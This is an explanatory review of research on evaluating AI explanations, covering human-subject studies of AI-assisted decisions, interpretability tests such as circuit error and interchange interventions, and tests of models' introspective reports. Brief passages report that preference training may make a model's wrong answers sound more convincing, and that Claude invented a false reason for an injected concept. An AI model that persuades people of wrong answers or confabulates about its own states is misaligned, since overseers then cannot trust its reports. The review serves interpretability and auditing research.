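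The language model that stood in for people in this study also matched them poorly. It made the same yes-or-no prediction as the volunteers only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement. High scores from artificial readers are therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a person.

Most people who use AI at work, such as a doctor given a suggested diagnosis, need to know whether its answer is right, not what it would say about the next case. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this with students. In one, 27 students solved visual puzzles in stages, working out which shape was missing from a grid. They got 37.0% right working alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% after they saw an explanation. The explanations did not improve accuracy, but they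 made the students more confident.

In another experiment, 100 students each solved ten such puzzles. Twenty worked alone, and the other 80 saw AI answers that were right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Students who also saw a fluent written explanation rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one in 16.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for students who instead saw the AI's probability for each possible answer. This seems to be a strong argument for replacing explanations with a plain statement of confidence.

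The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. Each group had 20 students and four wrong answers per student, so the percentages represent 13 and 30 successes out of 80. Across the four groups that had AI help, the differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). If the type of help made no difference, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 5.5% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. The groups also used different AI systems, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the explanations and a small network built for these puzzles supplying the probabilities. A list of probabilities also shows the second most likely answer, which a single confidence figure would not.

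The result reversed when Cohen and colleagues gave 80 other students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, again with six right and four wrong:

| What students saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
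| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the differences were well beyond chance, and only the students with ChatGPT-5's explanations did better than the AI's own 60%. Even they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a written question better than it suits a visual puzzle. The probabilities may have helped less because ChatGPT-5 was often very confident when it was wrong. Since the task, the AI and the style of explanation all changed between the experiments, nobody can tell which change caused the different results.

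Explanations do not always raise confidence. In a fact-checking study with about 200 people, Sun found that average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, 5.78 with one kind of explanation, and 5.70 with another.

### Explanations that people can check

To account for such mixed results, Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people check the AI's answer. Their best example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way out, a person has to solve the maze to be sure. If the AI draws the route, the person just has to follow it and look for walls. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. However, a route that runs into a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.

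Most explanations don't let the reader check the AI's answer the way a route through a maze does. If an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and highlights age and previous arrests, the judge learns what may have influenced the prediction but still can't tell whether it is correct. Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments and looked for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. They judged that the explanations allowed checking in five of the results, and the team did better in all five. The team did better in three of the other 24, but in those three it also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to making accurate decisions, although it may matter for finding faults in the model.

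The results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking. They classed an experiment with logic questions by Bansal and colleagues as a case where checking was impossible. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert explanations from that experiment, and students did worse than the AI with those but much better with ChatGPT-5's. Either ChatGPT-5's explanations were easier to check, or people can benefit from an explanation without checking it. The theory can't show which is true unless someone measures how easy an explanation is to check separately from whether it helped.

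More recent work gives the theory some support. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, reports that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a score for how well an explanation helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They sort answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a reader judged it correctly without the explanation. The score is the average of readers' accuracy in the four groups once they have seen the explanation. A reader who accepts everything gets 100% in the two groups of right answers and 0% in the two groups of wrong ones, so the score is 0.5, the same as guessing. If the score were plain accuracy over all answers, that reader would get 0.9 with a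 model that is right 90% of the time.

Using language models as readers, Zhu and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to score lower. One cause may be training on human preferences. Before that training, readers of one model's answers to school arithmetic problems caught 72% of the errors they had missed without an explanation. After it, they caught 60%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made wrong answers sound more convincing. A strong model also makes mistakes mainly on hard questions, so its errors may be harder to catch whatever explanation it gives.

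They also tested 19 students on mathematical problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. This shows only that the explanations gave no large benefit. The methods that did improve the score added information from outside the explanation, such as a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts. These additions helped readers judge the answer but did not describe how the model had reached it.

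A reader can therefore predict a model's answers without being able to judge whether they are right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about only 37% of the employees in Mayne and colleagues' data, which is worse than tossing a coin, but its explanations could still help a reader predict its answer about the next employee.

### Similarity to a human explanation

Testing people is slow and expensive, so many researchers compare a system's explanation with one that a person wrote or selected. In HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, a system must give an answer and pick out the sentences that support it. A program then compares those sentences with the ones a person chose. This gives a quick score that anyone can reproduce, but *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) shows that it is a poor measure of how much an explanation helps users.

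In one example, the question is about the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. The human explanation has two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari Desert and the other giving the desert's area as 900,000 km². A system answered correctly but picked the sentence about the town's location and an irrelevant one about the town's size. Half of the sentences it picked were right, and it found half of the right ones, so it scored 0.5. A system that picked the sentence about the desert's area and an irrelevant one would also score 0.5, even though only this second system would give the reader a sentence that contains the answer.

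Schuff and colleagues asked 75 people to rate the outputs of ten real systems and five artificial ones on, among other things, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5, where 1 means that the two rank the systems identically. The link between the main score and the ratings also weakened over time, and for some ratings it became negative among later systems. Schuff and colleagues see this as another case of Goodhart's law, since developers were competing on that score. Only five people rated each system, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but several earlier studies they cite also found weak links.

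Ratings don't measure benefit either. Schuff and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred one of two AI assistants and trusted it more, but made better decisions with the other. To find out whether an explanation helps with a task, researchers have to watch people do the task.

### Different readers of the same decision

Even a careful experiment measures the benefit to a particular group of readers. An explanation adds only what its reader doesn't already know. In Zhu and colleagues' study, explanations raised accuracy from 55% to 85% for language models that answered without reasoning, but didn't measurably help students who could already judge most of the answers themselves. Schuff and colleagues point out that a perfect explanation in Spanish is useless to someone who reads only English.

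Readers also want explanations for different purposes. The model predicts that the saleswoman will soon leave her job. Her manager, who may offer her a raise to keep her, needs evidence that she is likely to leave. The developer wants to know whether the model would have made the same prediction about a man. The saleswoman might want to know what would change the prediction, and whether the company's records about her are correct. A list of the features that influenced the model could be enough for the developer, but the manager could not judge from it whether to believe the prediction.

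Schuff and colleagues argue that researchers can assess the quality of an explanation objectively within a suitable group, such as developers or people with no technical training. But the researchers first have to choose the group and the task, and an explanation that passes for one group may fail for another.

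## Testing an explanation against the network's internal workings

A reader can predict a model's answers correctly and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Researchers with access to the network itself can look for the mechanism by ablating some parts, overwriting the activations in others, and comparing the results with what an explanation implies. In this field, called mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for explanations that identify both an algorithm, such as estimating the size of a sum while working out its last digit separately, and the components that carry out each step.

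*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to search for an explanation in a network's internal workings, each with its own test. Some researchers find a circuit that performs the task and then work out what its components compute. Others start with an algorithm and search the network for parts that might carry out its steps.

### Circuit error and interchange intervention accuracy

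The test for a circuit is whether it can reproduce the network's behaviour alone. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and count how often its output still matches that of the full network:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree) / (all inputs tested)

A circuit that agrees with the network on 97 inputs out of 100 has an error of 0.03. With language models, researchers often compare output probabilities instead of counting matches.

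The test for an algorithm intervenes on its intermediate steps. Take a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which has two inputs of 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for this uses two variables. P is 1 if at least one input is 1, Q is 1 if both are, and the output is 1 when P is 1 and Q is 0. Suppose an explanation says that certain neurons carry P. The test goes as follows:

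1. Choose a base input, such as (0, 0), and a source input, such as (1, 0).
2. Run the algorithm on the source and note the value of P, which is 1. Then run it on the base with P forced to 1. Q is 0, so the output is 1 instead of the usual 0.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations of the neurons said to carry P. Then run it on the base with those activations written in.
4. Check whether the network also outputs 1.

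Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the algorithm and the network agree:

IIA = (pairs with matching outputs) / (all pairs)

XOR has four possible inputs and therefore 16 pairs. If the outputs match for 14 of them, the accuracy is 0.875. Most tasks have far too many pairs to try them all, so researchers use a random sample.

Both tests have an obvious pass mark, an error of 0 or an accuracy of 1. If only one explanation could reach that mark, the tests would come close to providing a criterion. An explanation is identifiable when it is the only one that passes the test, and much of the recent criticism of the field is that this rarely happens.

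*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a very small network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X. A circuit containing only A has an error of 0, as does one containing only B or one containing both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because the two neurons are interchangeable.

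An intervention settles this case. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only B leaves A out, so it wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. But this works because it is obvious in advance which neurons to set. A large network may have backup paths that operate only on some inputs, and nobody has a general way to find the interventions that would expose them.

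### The XOR network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 with an error of 0. For each one, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations, which gave an average of 535.8 readings per circuit and 45,543 in all. They also tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to place their variables in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect placements, so they could not tell from this test which one the network used.

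A circuit can have so many interpretations because activations take a range of values. One neuron in another of their XOR networks has its highest activation when both inputs are 0, a lower one when exactly one input is 1, and its lowest when both are 1. Treating it as a logic gate requires choosing a threshold above which it counts as "on". With a threshold of −0.003, the neuron is on unless both inputs are 1. With a threshold of 0.321, it is on only when both inputs are 0. Each choice fits into a complete and correct account of how the network computes XOR, but the accounts disagree about whether the neuron is on for the input (0, 1).

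The count overstates how many different explanations there are, because some of the readings are not real rivals. In the published list of 24 readings for that circuit, the first and third agree on every neuron's value for all four inputs and differ only over how one neuron would respond to a combination of values that never occurs. The count also leaves some explanations out, because the search ignored gates spread over several neurons.

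The problem got worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Choosing the circuit with the fewest connections still left more than one explanation.

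These are toy networks, and larger models might have fewer competing explanations. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, probably because they had less spare capacity, and language models learn a great many tasks. However, the team also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers were again only three neurons wide, so this result is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters.

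There is some evidence from language models too. Researchers often use a task called indirect object identification. For example, given "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", the model has to continue with "Juana". *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subnetworks of one model that both do this task with perfect accuracy but share only 4.1% of their structure.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

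In the XOR network each variable belonged to particular neurons. Larger networks tend to spread information over many neurons, so researchers first translate the activations into a new set of numbers, intervene on some of those, and translate the result back. They usually require the translation to be linear, meaning that each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, although the definition of the test doesn't require this.

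Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible translation is allowed. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network perfectly, given five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with all finite strings of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
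- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the fact that activations which differ for every input also identify the input. A complicated enough translation can use them to work out what value the algorithm's variable should have. When a researcher changes that value, the translation back can pick activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The translation then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. A 1961 proof showed that Hempel and Oppenheim's definition had much the same problem, because it counted almost anything as an explanation.

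The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. The team used Pythia, a family of open language models, and a simple algorithm for indirect object identification, with one variable that records the order in which the names recur. With a flexible translation, the algorithm perfectly fitted models that had random weights and had learned nothing, at every size tested.

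The accuracy of linear translations, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only after full training. That seems a good reason to require them, but doing so assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some information is stored in other ways. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model on its own task, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

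The theorem guarantees only that a perfect translation exists, and finding one can be hard. On another task, comparing pairs of numbers, one of three algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy even with a flexible translation. Sutter and colleagues think the translation they used was too small. In another experiment with the sentences about names, they trained the translation on one set of names and tested it on another, and accuracy was low. Testing on unfamiliar names is therefore an easy way to catch a translation that has memorised its examples. They think such checks should play a crucial role, but don't say how far an explanation has to generalise before it counts as genuine.

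### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to respond. They had made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so some looked significant by chance. They wanted to warn colleagues whose standard analyses had the same flaw.

*Dead Salmons* takes its name from this experiment and applies the idea to neural networks. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it has learned must be an artefact. The paper collects earlier studies in which feature attribution, sparse autoencoders, searches for circuits and algorithm matching all produced plausible explanations of such networks.

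Its remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and compare the scores. The comparison gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of randomised copies)

If 7 out of 100 randomised copies do as well as the trained network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the finding could easily be an artefact.

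The paper tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some piece of information from a network's activations. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, probes told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer of randomised copies of the model, probably because words such as "dull" already indicate the verdict and random layers pass much of this on. When the probes identified parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than on the randomised copies. In a small Pythia model, probes for the location of places did clearly better on the final layers than on randomised copies, so training had added relevant information there.

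This test takes little compute, since 20 random copies are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. The paper calls it a low bar. It can reject an explanation that doesn't depend on training, but it can't choose between two explanations of a trained network that both beat the random copies.

More ambitiously, *Dead Salmons* also proposes that researchers state which questions about the network an explanation has to answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. Once they have made these choices, which explanation has the fewest errors is a matter of fact, and if several tie, researchers should report all of them. This would clarify many disputes, but it would not settle who is right about the initial choices. The paper concedes that its framework does not stop researchers from making choices that favour the explanation they prefer.

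### What two analysts would report

There is no agreed way to make some of the choices involved in looking for a circuit, such as what to replace ablated activations with, how to score a circuit, and how small it should be. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much these choices would matter to a company that had to file an explanation of its system with a regulator. For such a filing, two competent analysts using the same model and software should reach compatible conclusions.

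The study used indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Mahale varied seven kinds of choice, took every option from published work, and set the plan before the main run. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. No circuit met the required threshold in 8,279 of these. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers it mainly used and how many components it involved.

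Two of these settings picked at random produce different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in the early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it depends on a few components, mainly in the late layers. These two claims contradict each other, even though they describe the same model doing the same task.

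Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement, as a comparison of narrower groups shows:

| Pairs compared | Share with different claims |
|---|---|
| All settings that produced a claim | 73.2% |
| Settings with the same scoring metric | 59.4% |
| Circuits of the same size | 27.5% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

The circuits found by the searches are steadier than random circuits of the same size, so the searches do find something. If size isn't matched, random circuits look steadier, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component and always leads to the same claim.

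Mahale turns the measurement into a rule for filing. The analyst runs every combination of settings that a competent person could defend and finds the share of runs that produce the most common claim. A regulator chooses a tolerance α, and the claim is fit to file if its share is at least 1 − α. The loosest tolerance in the study, 0.20, requires a share of 80%, and the best claim reached barely half of that. A regulator could apply this rule without deciding which settings are correct.

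This is a pass mark, which is rare in explainability, but it measures agreement rather than truth. Large random circuits would pass easily because they all lead to the same claim. A company could also raise the share of settings that agree by listing fewer as defensible, though it would have to do so openly.

These numbers are not yet a good guide to the field. They come from a preprint by one author about one task in one small, old model. Mahale had planned to repeat the work on a second model but had not done so when the preprint came out in August 2026. The threshold discarded almost none of the settings that scored circuits by comprehensiveness but 78% of those that used sufficiency, so just over half of the surviving claims depend on a single metric. The 73.2% figure gives every combination equal weight, but real analysts probably favour a few popular ones and would agree more often.

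### Different circuits that do the same job

A more basic objection is that two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. The disagreement Mahale measured might therefore mostly reflect which of several equivalent circuits the software happened to return.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found good evidence of this in five Pythia models. The models had to copy from a list of unrelated words. Given "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C" again, a model has to continue with "D". The team extracted circuits separately for rarer and more common words, and repeated each extraction three times, producing 75 circuits in total.

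In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency looked different, sharing on average 37% of their combined connections. But two circuits for words of the same frequency shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from the search, not the words. Connections that the software found for only one frequency group improved performance on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as they did on that group. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups alone recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance.

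A negative result like this could mean that the tests are too weak to detect different mechanisms. To check, the team trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected the difference. However, the circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with common words scored 71.7% on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attributed this gap to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of what the others used.

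Mahale knew of this work and tested the objection by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, but two circuits that are each right about half the time would agree on half the examples by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

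That answer is weaker than it looks. A third of Mahale's claims came from circuits with only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and at the least accurate size, circuits got about 51% of examples right. Circuits that can hardly do the task can't show that the model has several ways of doing it. Mahale also used a family of search methods that Bayat Makou and colleagues avoided. When they tried one at the same circuit size, it recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy in the larger models, while their own method recovered 79% to 99%.

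Kappa stayed below 0.05 even at the sizes where Mahale's circuits were most accurate, so those circuits made their few mistakes on different examples. One good method may return interchangeable circuits while other methods return something else. If so, that would help a researcher who wants to know how the model works, but a regulator with two conflicting filings would still have to find out which came from a good method.

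### Groups of neurons that change an answer

Another common demonstration is to remove a small group of neurons and show that the model's answer changes. In a recent example from the company Goodfire, removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons in such a group are necessary and whether other neurons would work equally well.

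Yavuz tested three smaller models on two-step questions. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model first has to identify the main character as Simba and then answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

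A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test all of them. The full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases (3 of 10 for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third), two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone.

Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model initially had only a slight preference for the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. This is plausible because almost any intervention can change a model's answer when its preference is slight, and the number of sufficient subsets then reflects the model's confidence more than its mechanism. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data. The study is also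 small, with at most 11 questions per model and no model above 1.7 billion parameters.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply to these results is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. It is good enough if it lets people predict and control what a network does, even if another explanation would work equally well. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view sympathetically and draw a comparison with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

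The comparison works only when the rival explanations agree on every prediction that matters. Rival circuits often don't, unlike the two formulations of mechanics. In the network with two copies of its input, the circuit with only A predicts every ordinary output correctly. But someone who relied on it to switch the output off would ablate A and find the output unchanged, because B still works. Language models can behave like this too. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated important components, others made up for the loss, which they called the Hydra effect.

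Yavuz's other experiment is a harder case, because the finding did support some prediction and control. A small model had to choose the right capital from two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. Zeroing the same 12 had nearly as large an effect on ten new questions. One might naturally conclude that these neurons hold the model's knowledge of capitals.

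Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals, and the answer barely changed. The activations are almost the same whatever the question. Setting them to zero removed a steady signal that the model needs in order to answer, and there was no sign that it removed anything about Paris.

A defender of the reply can fairly say that the natural conclusion failed because it made a wrong prediction about the swap. This suggests that prediction and control can be a demanding standard if the tests are varied enough. Sutter and colleagues' flexible translations fail the same standard, because they don't work on unfamiliar names. But in both cases the usual checks would have passed the explanation, and somebody had to think of the test that exposed the problem. *Dead Salmons*, which largely shares the pragmatic view, adds that a measure of usefulness needs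 a comparison with random networks, or it may reward artefacts.

If an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one, people must decide which predictions and interventions it has to get right, and how often. That depends on what they want it for. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour has to know about every path that can produce it, whereas someone who only wants to forecast ordinary outputs can manage with one.

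## Testing a model's reports of its own internal states

To grade a model's report about its own internal state, researchers need to determine that state without relying on the report. When a model added 36 and 59, researchers had a graph of its active components, which showed no sign of carrying a one. They usually have no comparable evidence. If a model writes that a certain word came to mind, a reader can't tell from its raw activations whether the claim is true.

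Researchers have put a known state into the network, tested whether a state can be rebuilt from its description, and compared a model's reports about itself with what another model can work out about it from outside.

### Planting a state

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Claude models with a technique called concept injection. For a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The difference, v, is a pattern of numbers that represents bread. In a later conversation, a program adds the pattern to the activations h in one layer, multiplied by a strength α:

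h′ = h + αv

In the prompt, researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" and will do so on some trials, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about. If the injected concept is bread, nothing in the text mentions bread. To succeed, the model has to report an injection before it writes the word, and then name the right concept. If it wrote about bread first, it could infer the injection from its own sentences.

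Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when tested on 50 words at the best layer and strength. A model that always answered yes would "detect" every injection, so Lindsey ran 100 trials without an injection, and the standard Claude models never claimed to detect anything. To check whether the patterns made models say yes to any question, Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions whose normal answer is no. Yes answers did not become more common. The pattern might also make a model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming to detect a thought would let it do so. Lindsey therefore invited the model to discuss any concept it chose if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

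A model's ability to recognise an injected concept depends heavily on the question it is asked. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept.

These experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside researchers have no access to Claude's activations, so they can't repeat the experiments on Claude and have used open models instead. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could still be several percent. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials and Llama in 31.7%,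 but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is odd without being able to tell what it is.

On their control questions, an injection at one setting led Qwen to report feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it gave either of those answers, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the result.

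*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how detection works in another open model, Gemma 3 27B. Some components respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other components that would produce a default "no". Naming the concept depends mostly on separate, later layers, which fits the finding about apples. Before its training as an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In the finished assistant, disabling the mechanism that makes it refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A detection rate therefore depends partly on how developers have trained a model to talk about itself. Prompts also affect results. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), including a document about introspection in the prompt lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% but raised a Qwen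 model's.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even a perfect score on the original test would be ambiguous. On every injection trial, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are both true, so a yes could mean either. They added trials with no injection but with a prompt such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced the Claude result, often reported these prompts as injections. When the models could also choose "manipulated text", they still failed to distinguish it from injection. Llama mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

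An obsessive prompt probably does put a network into an unusual state, so these answers have some basis, but they are wrong about the cause. Singh and colleagues leave open the possibility that models can introspect, but they want evidence that a report comes from a representation of the internal state rather than a simple reaction to it. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers grew too large could pass the injection test without monitoring itself in any richer sense. Lindsey accepts that the Claude experiments do not directly demonstrate such a representation.

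Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a report can be partly right. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the activation pattern for "bread" into the activations before that word, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word. Injecting the pattern after the word did not have a similar effect, so the answer depended on the earlier activations. But Claude also made up a reason for having thought of bread, when the real reason was the injection.

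Concept injection can show that a model's report depends on an internal change, because the researchers made the change themselves. It can't show whether the model's reports about states they didn't plant are accurate. For example, a model that sometimes notices the injected concept "bread" may still be wrong about how it adds two numbers.

### Rebuilding a state from its description

Natural language autoencoders don't need a planted state, because they use the original activation as the answer key. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the training in detail. One pass goes as follows:

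1. The model under study reads a text. A program takes its activation h at one token in one layer, and scales it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the model, receives a fixed prompt with h in place of one token. It writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's layers up to the chosen one, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ.
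4. The program computes the error ‖h − ĥ‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers.
5. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a low error.

The score compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average error) / (average error when guessing the average)

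Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor produces (0.5, 0.9). The squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If the average activation is (0.3, 0.9), guessing that average gives a squared error of 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, so the score for this activation is 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.8. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The formula does not require a description to be true, or even readable. The verbalizer and the reconstructor are trained together, so they could develop a private code in which "Tuesday" means that the text is about chemistry. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers avoided this by first training both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". The final descriptions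 may therefore sound like thoughts partly because the training began with Claude's guesses about a model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was probably relying on ordinary meaning. But a false statement can also improve the reconstruction. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The name still indicates the right subject, so it can help the reconstructor produce a better estimate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also reports a case where the reconstruction depended on wording that made a false claim.

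Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims about the text. Claims about its general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. These findings cover only claims about the text, and the claims that matter most to an auditor are about what the model was planning or suspecting.

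More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims in descriptions of a model's activations. In the Claude autoencoders, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the reconstructions improved. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Chen reduced this increase by training on the whole range of activations that a description could fit, instead of a single one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions exposed hidden knowledge, misleading hints and silent fabrications. All the results improved early in training, but long training made some worse. A good reconstruction score shows that a description carries information about the activation,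 but not which of its sentences are true.

### Corroborating the descriptions

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and the auditors looked for other evidence of what the descriptions suggested. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began and suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. One prompt contained the word "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language. The faulty data is strong support for the descriptions because it existed whether or not they were accurate.

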